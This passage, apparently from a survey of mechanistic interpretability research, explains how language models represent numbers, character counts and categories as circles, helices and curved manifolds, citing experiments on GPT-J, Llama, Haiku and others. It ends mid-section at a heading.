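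For each c, this is a weighted sum of two values that the network has already computed. On a single circle, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds their scores. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 on the circle with k = 14 but −0.99 on the circle with k = 35. If all five circles count equally, this answer's total is 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

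A weighted sum of these five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies, the loss (a measure of prediction error) rose sharply. Removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%.

### The pizza method

The sum formulas multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. Attention can do this, because it multiplies what it copies from one token by a weight that depends on others. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the method above the clock and tested what a transformer learns when its attention weights are constant. Their network, which added modulo 59, still formed circles and still learned the task perfectly. But it started from the midpoint of the two points:

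½(cos θ_a + cos θ_b, sin θ_a + sin θ_b) = cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2) · (cos((θ_a + θ_b)/2), sin((θ_a + θ_b)/2))

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre, at half the angle of the answer. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer fall on the same line, so the lines divide the disc into slices like a pizza. The MLP then has to double the angle. It can do this with the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which needs only absolute values that an MLP can easily compute. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) identifies the procedure in trained networks as a form of numerical integration.

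The pizza method can be recognised from the network's output, because the score for each answer carries an extra factor, |cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2)|. With this factor, the formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores from one circle of the constant-attention network, compared with 75% without it. The factor is zero when the two numbers lie opposite each other. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish their totals. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles. The constant-attention network's accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

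Zhong and colleagues concluded that transformers with strong attention learn the clock algorithm and those with weak attention learn the pizza algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They took the two example networks from Zhong's group, grouped the neurons by frequency and analysed each group as a whole. In both networks, the inputs to each group formed the same flat disc of midpoints, and two principal components captured more than 99% of the variance. They argue that the pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes one shared method behind both types. All sides agree on the circles, but they disagree about how a network gets from two circles to the circle that represents the answer.

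Networks can also represent numbers without circles. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had circular embeddings, and among networks with two to four layers the share was 6% to 12%. Some of the others placed the numbers on a line or on a looping curve in three dimensions. The usual analysis can also miss circles that are present. Networks trained on modular multiplication appeared to use a mixture of all frequencies, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mixture disappears when the numbers are written as powers of a single number and ordered by exponent. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 = 3² and 4 = 3⁴. Multiplying 2 by 4 then means adding the exponents, which gives 3⁶ = 1, and the network adds exponents on a circle.

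### A line and four circles

Circles are less obviously useful for ordinary addition, which doesn't involve taking a remainder. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three general language models add two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, solved 80.5% of the problems, Pythia-6.9B solved 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B solved 98.0%. All three models read each of these numbers as one token.

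The researchers took GPT-J's activations after the first layer for the numbers 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves of different periods. The strongest short waves repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers below 100, the first principal component was also close to a straight line. They therefore modelled the activation for a number a as

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

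The list in brackets has nine entries, one for the line and two for each circle, and the matrix C maps them into the activation space. To fit C, they reduced the activations to 100 principal components and used linear regression. They chose the period 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. The period-2 "circle" is only two points, since sin(πa) is zero for every whole number a.

Like the weekday circle, the helix fits additivity but not the claim that each concept is represented by one direction. It is also partly reducible in the sense that Engels and colleagues defined. If all numbers from 0 to 99 are equally common, whether a number is even is independent of its remainder after division by 5, so the period-2 and period-5 parts are separate features, while the period-10 circle depends on both.

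To test the fit, Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching on the first number of a sum in GPT-J and measured how much the logit of the new correct answer rose. They then repeated this with only the part of the activation captured by the helix or by one of three baselines: nine principal components, circles without the line, and a polynomial with nine terms. The table gives the largest effect at any layer, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts.

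| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix reproduced 86% of the whole activation's effect, PCA 73% and the polynomial 37%. The circles alone reached 82%, so the line added little. For division, multiplication and the equation, PCA did better than the helix, which suggests that GPT-J's number representations have structure that the helix leaves out.

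Overfitting is unlikely because the helix still beat PCA on numbers left out of the fit, and a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect on the output. Removing the helix's dimensions harmed addition about as much as removing the entire activation.

### Working out 27 + 35

On the period-10 circle, 27 is at seven tenths of a turn (252°) and 35 is at five tenths (180°). Adding these gives twelve tenths, which is two tenths past a full turn (72°), so the answer ends in 2. The angle-sum formulas give the same point. The (cosine, sine) coordinates are (−0.31, −0.95) for 27 and (−1, 0) for 35, so the cosine of the sum is (−0.31)(−1) − (−0.95)(0) = 0.31 and its sine is (−0.95)(−1) + (−0.31)(0) = 0.95.

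Every number that ends in 2 lies at this point, so position on the period-10 circle is not enough to distinguish 62 from 52. Addition works the same way on the other circles. On the period-2 circle, 27 and 35 are both odd and each add half a turn, so the answer is even. On the period-5 circle, two fifths of a turn plus zero gives two fifths. On the period-100 circle, 27 hundredths of a turn plus 35 hundredths gives 62 hundredths. The next table gives scores for some candidate answers, based on the cosine of their angular distance from the sum on each circle, with all circles weighted equally.

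| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 61 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.998 | 1.12 |
| 67 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 52 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 162 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 |

The period-100 circle gives a number's approximate position within its hundred but hardly separates 61 from 62. The period-10 circle separates them clearly, and the circles with periods 2 and 5 widen the margin. Only the line separates 62 from 162, and a rough estimate of size is enough for that.

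In this scheme, the strongest wrong answers below 100 are 52 and 72, and GPT-J's mistakes fit this pattern. Its wrong numerical answers were 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether the model was failing to carry, but errors of −10 were no more common when the units digits required a carry. They instead attributed the errors to the last step, where the model converts the helix to logits, because those logits also rise and fall with a period of 10.

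A line alone would not be precise enough for addition. The researchers fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of numbers with an R² of 0.997 (1 would be a perfect fit), then added numbers by adding their positions on the line. For answers up to 100, this method was correct less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was correct more than 80% of the time.

### From two helices to one

GPT-J assembles the sum on the last token of the prompt, the equals sign. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the process in three stages:

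- Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token.
- The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
- The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few heads, turn that helix into logits for the answer.

Twenty of GPT-J's 448 attention heads restored 83.9% of the effect of all the heads. Eleven of the twenty carry the helices of a and b, five pass the sum to the output, and four do some of both. Eleven of the 28 MLPs restored 95% of the effect of all the MLPs. About 1% of the MLP neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems, and their inputs rose and fell with a, b and a + b with the same periods as the helix. At some layers, a helix for a + b reproduced the last token's activation better than 27 principal components did.

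The researchers call this the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that multiplies cosines and sines. They showed that a helix for a + b appears, but a pizza-like method would also produce one. The evidence was weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, where the helix for a + b explained less of the output. Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama adds months in base 10, have since located part of the missing mechanism. A set of 28 neurons at layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, computes sums for all the tasks the researchers tested. The neurons form separate groups, each handling one period, such as 2, 5 or 10.

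### Rival accounts

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already found waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in GPT-2 XL after training it further on addition to 99.7% accuracy. Deleting the long waves from the MLP outputs cut accuracy to 35.9%, and the wrong answers tended to be off by 10, 50 or 100. Deleting the short waves from the attention outputs cut accuracy to 78.4%, and the errors were smaller than 6. Long waves thus give the rough size of the answer and short waves its exact remainder. This is close to the helix account, except that Zhou, Fu and colleagues attribute the remainders mainly to attention, while Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the sum to the MLPs. The two groups studied different models, so both may be right.

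In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) proposed instead that models represent each decimal digit on its own circle. They trained circular probes on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with 1,800 numbers and tested them on 200 others. In base 10, the probes recovered every digit of 91% of the numbers for Llama and 92% for Mistral. In most other bases, accuracy rarely exceeded 20%, and a probe that read the whole number from one large circle was correct less than 1% of the time.

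The digit code and the helix both place the units digit on a circle, but they represent the tens differently. In the digit code, 20 and 29 occupy the same point on the tens circle, and 30 is a tenth of a turn further on. On the helix's period-100 circle, each number is a hundredth of a turn from the next, so 29 is much closer to 30 than to 20. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted that circle without the numbers that end in 3 and found that 93 landed between 89 and 95. This supports a smooth curve, though the digit code would also have placed 93 with the other nineties.

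Levy and Geva's intervention does not settle the matter either. They moved the representation of one digit to the opposite side of its circle, so flipping the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The output was exactly right for 10% to 15% of the numbers, depending on the digit, and close for about half. This result fits both a tens-digit circle and a period-100 circle, because half a turn on either shifts the number by 50. It is evidence against a single direction for size, since the same kind of edit along a straight line succeeded less than 1% of the time.

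How a model represents numbers probably depends on how it splits them into tokens. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that Gemma, which reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, arranges the digits of the answer in a circle in its deeper layers. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that activations during longer sums cluster around ten points, one for each output digit. Each cluster splits further according to the carry from the column to the right, and errors concentrate between clusters. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that different sets of neurons handle the units, tens and hundreds largely independently, and that a separate mechanism appears to handle the carry. These findings concern how models compute and write answers, so they are compatible with a smooth helix representing the input.

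*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each apply a simple rule, rather than with any single method. This account overlaps with the helix account, since a neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 2 applies a simple rule and also detects one position on the period-10 circle.

The simplest alternative to a helix is a single direction that tracks a number's size. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) reports that linear probes can predict the logarithm of a number. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), such probes reached an R² above 0.998 for Mistral 7B on one dataset but only 0.51 in another test. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that larger numbers lie closer together, as on a logarithmic scale. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*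 (2026) reconciles the linear and logarithmic findings by noting that a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches. There, the logarithm of a number's size explains 55% to 63% of the variance in the distances between numbers, while the number of digits explains 8% to 15%. The study did not test for periodic structure, because that test was planned only if size fitted badly, so its results are not evidence against circles.

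A size direction and a set of circles can coexist, as they do in the helix. The size direction cannot account for exact answers, because an error of 0.02 in the base-2 logarithm turns 500 into 507. Probes based on waves recover exact values much better. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) recovered integers from embeddings almost without error for most models, and its probes scored zero on shuffled embeddings. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extended the result to numbers in ordinary sentences, across six models from three families.

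A size direction would naturally be used to compare two numbers, and the Qwen models mentioned earlier do use one that way, but Llama 3 8B may not. Levy and Geva gave it pairs of numbers that differ in one digit. It chose the larger number in 94% of cases when the units differed, 97% when the tens differed and 92% when the hundreds differed. If the model were comparing positions on a line, the pairs that differ in the hundreds should have been the easiest.

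### Waves without a usable code

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined, including word vectors that predate transformers. The peaks even appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. A peak therefore does not show that a model has learned to use remainders.

They proved that a linear probe needs a peak to read a remainder, but that a peak alone is not enough. Suppose a network stores the even numbers 0, 2 and 4 at positions 0, 0.1 and 0.2 on a line, and the odd numbers 1, 3 and 5 at 1, 1.1 and 1.2. A cut-off at 0.5 separates odd from even. If the network instead stores the numbers 0 to 5 at positions 0 to 5, the averages of the odd and even numbers are still 1 apart, so the period-2 wave is just as strong, but no single cut-off separates odd from even.

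The same gap appears in trained networks. Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on identical text and scored linear probes on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Probes for a number's remainder after division by 10 scored 85 on a transformer but no better than chance on an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, although the LSTM's period-10 wave was stronger. When the researchers replaced every number in the transformer's training text with a random draw, the Fourier peaks remained but the probe fell to chance. These results weaken earlier arguments that rest on Fourier peaks alone, but they do not affect the deletions by Zhou and colleagues or the interventions on the helix, which tested what the models use.

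Fu and colleagues also trained transformers on addition alone. When the numbers were long enough to need several tokens, the networks learned clean codes for remainders by 2, 5 and 10, because each output token is a modular sum. When every number fitted in one token, the result varied with the random seed. Training in base 15 produced codes for remainders by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary periods and the probes did no better than chance. Unlike 15, 16 is not a product of smaller numbers with no common factor.

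## Counting characters along a curved line

The weekdays and numbers in the previous sections appear in the text as tokens. A language model can also track a quantity that the text never mentions. In documents with a fixed line width, such as old emails, source code and court rulings, each line ends at the last word that fits. To predict the line breaks, a model must estimate how many characters the current line already holds. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, represents this count along a curve, and they worked out how the model builds and uses the curve.

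### What the model has to work out

Tokens reach a model as integers, with no information about how many characters each one contains. The model has to add up the token lengths since the last newline, infer the line width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. The earlier lines give only bounds on the width, because the words on each line fit and the first word of the next line did not.

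In the paper's main example, the line limit is 50 characters and the current line holds 42. The likely next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop. Only eight remain, so Haiku should start a new line, and it gives the newline a probability of 0.79.

The researchers removed the newlines from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability.

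### One number, six dimensions

A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, but this result alone doesn't show that the model represents the count along a single direction.

The group also used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several layers. Among its 10 million elements, ten responded smoothly to the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widened as the count increased. At most counts, two elements were active at once.

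This pattern suggested a curve. The researchers averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance. The averages form something like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three. The curve has an intrinsic dimension of one, because one number fixes a position on it, but it bends through about six dimensions of the activation space.

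The representation is fairly noisy. Probes trained to pick the exact count from 150 options were typically off by five characters. Activations for neighbouring counts therefore overlap, and the curve probably has no gaps like those Gupta and colleagues found between weekdays.

Nearby counts have similar vectors. As the distance between counts grows, the cosine similarity of their vectors becomes negative, then positive again. The group calls this pattern ringing, and it corresponds to ripples in the curve. Ripples in a PCA plot would be weak evidence on their own. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes "phantom oscillations", waves that PCA can produce from noise or from any quantity that varies smoothly. But the ringing also appears in the similarities between dictionary elements, which do not depend on a PCA plot, and interventions have tested the subspace directly.

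### Why the curve ripples

Suppose neighbouring counts must lie a distance δ apart for the model to distinguish them despite the noise. On a straight line from the origin, count 150 would then lie at 150δ, 150 times as far out as count 1. Transformers handle such a range of lengths badly, partly because they rescale activations to a similar length before each step.

Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would keep the counts distinct, but it would use 150 dimensions for one quantity. It would also make 42 as different from 43 as from 120, so the representation would handle small errors poorly.

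Gurnee and colleagues use a toy model to show what a compromise looks like. They place the points around a circle, so that there are no ends to deal with, and ask for vectors that are similar to their close neighbours and perpendicular to all others. In 150 dimensions this is possible. They then look for the best approximation in five. Because the desired similarity depends only on how far apart two points are, a Fourier transform splits it into waves, and the best approximation keeps the strongest ones. These are a constant, a wave that goes around the circle once and a wave that goes around twice. As on the number helix, each wave takes two dimensions. If each point should resemble only its very closest neighbours, all the waves have nearly equal weight, and the similarity of two points at an angle θ is about

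(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

This is 1 at 0°, 0 at 72°, −0.25 at 104°, 0 at 144° and 0.2 at 180°. The missing waves would have cancelled these swings, so ringing is the error left by fitting the points into too few dimensions.

In return, the model gets finer resolution without longer vectors. In the five-dimensional version, all points are at distance 1 from the origin, and neighbouring points are 41% further apart than on a plain circle of that radius. With 150 points, the gap between neighbours is 0.059. On a straight line with the same spacing, the last point would be 8.9 units from the origin.

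The ripples also appeared in a simulation that used no Fourier transform. The group placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, made each point attract the six nearest on either side and repel the rest, and let them settle. The points formed a rippled curve with the same kind of ringing. Narrowing the zone of attraction or adding dimensions increased the ripples. In three dimensions, the curve looked like the seam of a baseball, much like the curves that Modell and colleagues found for colours, dates and years.

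In the Fourier version, unlike in most rippled curves, a single matrix can turn the vector for any count into the vector for a slightly higher count. The matrix turns each wave by its own fixed angle, which moves every point along the curve by the same number of steps. The 51-degree rotation that takes each weekday to the next works the same way. Haiku's real curve has ends, and it stretches at high counts, but waves still explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components.

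### How attention builds the count

An attention head divides a total attention of 1 among the current token and those before it. The paper's appendix describes how one head could use this to count characters. The head gives each token since the last newline, say, 0.05 of its attention and the rest to the newline. Each token contributes its length in characters, and the newline contributes nothing, so the output is proportional to the character count. After four tokens with 5, 3, 6 and 4 characters, the output is 0.05 × 18 = 0.9. This head would run out of attention after 20 tokens.

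Haiku's token embeddings already reflect how long each token is, and five heads in the first layer use this to make a rough count of the characters in the line so far. For about the first four tokens of a line, one of these heads attends only to the newline, and its output favours counts of 5 to 20 characters and suppresses counts of 30 to 80. By about the eighth token, it no longer attends to the newline and defaults to about 40 characters, or eight tokens of five characters each. It lowers this estimate if the tokens it attends to are short and raises it if they are long. The other heads do the same but stop attending to the newline at different points, so together they cover longer lines.

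Each of these heads writes its output along nearly a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added. A head's output is a weighted sum of what it reads, so it cannot produce much curvature that its input lacks. Second-layer heads repeat the procedure with the first estimate as an additional input, which makes the count more precise. Predictions from the five first-layer heads had an R² of 0.93, and those from eleven heads across both layers reached 0.97. The analysis leaves out the MLPs because attention affected the count representation four times as strongly as they did.

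### Comparing the count with the line width

The model stores the width of each finished line on the newline token that ends it, along a curve like the one for the character count. It compares the line width with the character count using attention heads that the paper calls boundary heads. Like any attention head, a boundary head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix and each earlier token's activation by another. The dot product of the two results determines how strongly the head attends to that earlier token.

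Before a boundary head applies its matrices, the vectors for a character count *i* and a line width *k* are most similar when *i* = *k*, but their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. The matrices rotate the curve of counts relative to the curve of widths, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the current line is almost full, whatever the line's width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

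On a single circle with an angle φ per character, the calculation would be simple. If the head's rotation is worth ε characters, its score is

cos((k − i − ε)φ)

The score is highest when exactly ε characters remain. A one-dimensional representation could only give the product of the character count and the line width. For 42 characters, that product is 2,100 at a width of 50 and 4,200 at a width of 100, so the score would be higher for the line with more room left. This is the group's main reason for saying that a model needs more than one dimension here. Number comparisons in the Qwen models show that not every model uses its curves this way.

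One boundary head is not enough to determine how many characters remain, because it gives similar outputs for 5 and 17. Haiku has sets of about three boundary heads, each with a different rotation. In one set, the first head's output changes most between 0 and 10 remaining characters and between 15 and 20, the second's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. Each head's output lies nearly on a line, but their sum is an evenly spaced curve in two dimensions, which capture 92% of the variance.

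### Deciding whether the next word fits

About 90% of the way through the model, the activations represent both the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the likely next word. The two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Each follows a curve that bends only moderately, probably because the range of values is now small. Since the two vectors are added, a flat boundary can separate the combinations in which the word fits from those in which it doesn't. With 8 characters remaining and a word that needs 10, the sum falls on the side where the line should break.

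The researchers found this boundary from averages, then applied it to real activations. It predicted whether a newline should follow with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the error comes from the model's incorrect predictions of the next word.

Haiku seems to check only whether the most likely next word fits on the line. If it gave the newline the probability of every word that doesn't fit, its predictions at the end of a line should otherwise match those for the same text without line breaks, but they were quite different. How the model treats words made of several tokens is unknown.

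### Changing the count

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues first deleted the count subspace from one early layer. Prediction error rose sharply when the next token was a newline and changed little otherwise. For comparison, they also deleted a random subspace of the same size.

They then changed the count in the "aluminum" example. From the activation they subtracted the average for 42 characters and added the average for another count c:

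new activation = old activation − μ₄₂ + μ_c

The experiment substituted a different character count in three neighbouring early layers on the last two tokens, with the earlier token's count set six characters lower to match. Changing only the six-dimensional count subspace changed whether the model broke the line. The same substitution in the two-dimensional subspace for remaining characters also controlled the newline prediction.

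The researchers also used the mechanism to disrupt the count by changing the text instead of editing the activations. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous newline also attend to the string @@, which marks the start of a section in listings of changes to code. When the researchers inserted @@ into the "aluminum" text without changing the length of the line, these heads attended to it and the newline prediction failed. They tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions. Most lowered the probability of a newline only moderately, and the few that disrupted it badly were mostly code symbols or delimiters. Strings that drew more attention away from the previous newline tended to disrupt the prediction more. The researchers compare this to optical illusions that make a line look longer than it is. The result is good evidence for the counting heads in particular, because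 it came from a prediction about text that the researchers had not used to find them.

### Ten elements or one curve

The group considers it equally valid to describe the character count by which of the ten dictionary elements are active and how strongly, or as a position on a continuous curve. The ten elements alone reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near each element's vector. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports the same kind of local coverage for other concepts.

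Dictionaries of three different sizes gave elements with very similar ranges, although some elements also split according to line width. The division of the curve was therefore not arbitrary. Gurnee and colleagues compare the elements to place cells, neurons in mammals that fire when the animal is at a particular location.

Describing a boundary head by dictionary elements takes a long list of interactions between each count element and each width element, while on the curve the same operation is one rotation. The group calls the extra burden of the longer description a "complexity tax", because a description by elements can be correct and still be much more complicated than necessary.

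Another drawback of the curve is that researchers have to know which quantity to look for. The group began with only probes and patching and made little progress. They trained probes for a mixture of token position and line width, which the model does not represent cleanly, and did not expect the width to be represented only on newline tokens. They found the right quantities by examining the dictionary elements. Even then, dozens of elements looked vaguely related to newlines until the researchers tested them on text wrapped at known widths.

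Line breaking suits this approach unusually well because the task is common in training text, the model does it well, and a short program can label every token with its exact character count. The researchers suspect that the structure is so clear because the model is good at the task. They relied on dictionary elements alone for the less numerical steps, such as choosing the next word, and they did not study how the model infers the line width from several lines of unequal length or handles uncertainty about its count.

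### The same curve in other models

Haiku's weights are private, so outside researchers study open models instead. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents to 150 characters per line and looked for a representation of the character count in several model families.

| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Best layer for probe | Probe R² | Variance in first three components |
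|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (all sizes) | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

The smaller Pythia model represents the count about as clearly as the larger one but predicts far fewer newlines, so representing the count clearly is not enough to do the task. Model size does not explain the differences between families. The largest GPT-2 scored 19.7%, well below Pythia 410M, which is a smaller model. T-Tech suggests that the training data matters more.

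In the stronger models, the average activations again formed a helix-like curve, mostly within three dimensions instead of six. One turn of the helix took about 155 characters, close to the 150-character lines in the data. Because the study used only one line width, it cannot show whether this period is a property of the models or reflects the range of counts in the sample. It also did not include interventions.

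Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, deleted the three main components at layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B. This greatly increased line-breaking errors, while deleting three random dimensions had little or no effect. They then tested whether improving the curve would improve the model. Llama's line breaks missed the correct width by 13.5 characters on average, over widths up to 300. The researchers trained a small add-on to the model's weights to move the average activation for each count towards its place on an ideal helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. This reduced the average error to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on correct line breaks.

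However, when the researchers copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error fell just from 13.5 to 12.9. Ordinary training also barely improved the helix's fit to the ideal shape, raising R² from 0.69 to 0.73, while training on the shape raised it to 0.93. Llama needs this subspace to break lines, but an imperfect helix was probably not the main cause of its errors. Training on the shape must have changed something else that later layers use.

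Models also compare two curves in tasks other than line breaking. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences of a given length that end in a given word. Three heads at layer 18 read the target length and respond more strongly as the end approaches. Each peaks at a different distance from the end, much like Haiku's boundary heads.

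The same heads work when the prompt doesn't state a length. After two random strings of equal length, the model predicts that the third will be the same length, and it stores that length on each string's closing mark. When the researchers replaced the activations there with those from strings of 10 to 24 characters, the model predicted that a string of 30, 40 or 50 characters would end at roughly the shorter length. The vectors for target length and current position lay on two curves. They were most similar where position and target matched, and they showed the ringing seen in Haiku.

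A search through ordinary text and chat logs found these heads active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes and table cells. Dunefsky and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so they show the range of uses but not how often the model relies on the heads. Gurnee and Ameisen also led the Haiku study, so no independent group has yet confirmed the match between the two models.

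## Categories as polytopes and hierarchies as orthogonal directions

Weekdays, numbers and character counts have an order that their curves follow, but categories such as "mammal" and "bird" are unordered alternatives within a broader category, "animal". In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Park, Choe and colleagues worked out what geometry such concepts should have if a model represents each one linearly, and tested the result on Google's Gemma-2B and Meta's LLaMA-3-8B. They concluded that a set of alternatives forms a polytope with one corner for each alternative, and that each step down a hierarchy is at right angles to the level above it. Other interpretability researchers objected that the same method finds these shapes in random data. They were right about some of the evidence, and the controls that the group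 added in response show which parts depend on the model.

### Choosing the angles

The group's 2023 theory of linear representation covered only concepts defined by pairs of words, such as "man" and "woman". "Animal" has no such pairs, because no word differs from "dog" only in not naming an animal. The new theory therefore starts from yes-or-no features, such as whether the next word names an animal.

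Like the 2023 theory, it covers only the last step of a language model. The model turns a text x into a final activation λ(x). Each token y in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector γ(y), and the token's logit is the dot product of the two vectors. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x) · γ(y′)), summed over all tokens y′

The output depends on the activations and unembedding vectors only through their dot products, so the model's behaviour does not determine the angles between unembedding vectors. Suppose the activation is (1, 3) and the vector for "dog" is (2, 1), which gives a logit of 5. If we double the first coordinate of every unembedding vector and halve that of every activation, the logit is still 0.5 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 5. But this change moves two unembedding vectors at (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, to (2,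 1) and (2, −1), which are only 53 degrees apart.

To say that two concepts are at right angles, we therefore need a rule for choosing the coordinates. The group's rule uses pairs of concepts that can vary freely, which they call causally separable. The language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A causal inner product is one that puts all such pairs at right angles. Park and colleagues estimate it by whitening the vocabulary:

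g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

Whitening subtracts the average unembedding vector, then rescales the space so that the vectors for the whole vocabulary vary equally in every direction. If the tokens are spread three times as widely along one axis as along the others, it divides that coordinate by three. Applying the inverse change to the activations keeps the predictions the same.

The results depend on whitening. When the group centred Gemma's vectors without whitening them, the right angles between levels of a hierarchy disappeared. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) likewise found that a hierarchical sparse autoencoder trained on unembedding vectors learned no coherent features without whitening.

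### Raising "animal" without favouring mammals

Suppose a model gives the next word a probability of 0.2 for "dog", 0.1 for "eagle" and 0.7 for "car". Adding the vector for "animal" to the activation should make animal words more likely. If it multiplies the weight of every animal word by four, the weights become 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, and the probabilities become 0.42, 0.21 and 0.37. "Dog" is still twice as likely as "eagle". If the vector had instead multiplied "dog" by six and "eagle" by two, it would also have pushed the model towards mammals, so it would be a blend of "animal" and "mammal".

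By Park and colleagues' definition, a direction represents a concept if adding the direction raises the probability of that concept and leaves unchanged any concepts that are causally separable from it or subordinate to it. The contrast between mammals and birds is subordinate to "animal" because words for mammals and words for birds are all animal words.

The definition has a strong consequence, which is their Theorem 4. Adding a vector ℓ to the activation changes the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" by ℓ · (g(dog) − g(cat)). That contrast is also subordinate to "animal", so the change must be zero. Hence all animal words have the same dot product with the animal direction. The same argument applies to any two words that are not animals, and a suitable choice of origin sets their shared value to zero:

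ℓ · g(y) = b if y is an animal word, and 0 if it is not

The constant b is positive, since adding the direction must favour animals. In a perfect representation, "cat" and "dog" have the same value, b, along this direction. The group expects training only to approximate this, with values that scatter narrowly around b and 0.

The constant b also gives the direction a length. A direction has no length on its own, because adding twice as much of it strengthens the same concept. Without fixed lengths, the result of subtracting "animal" from "mammal" would be arbitrary. Park and colleagues therefore represent "animal" as a vector of length b, and the contrast between mammals and birds becomes the bird vector minus the mammal vector.

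### Corners and right angles

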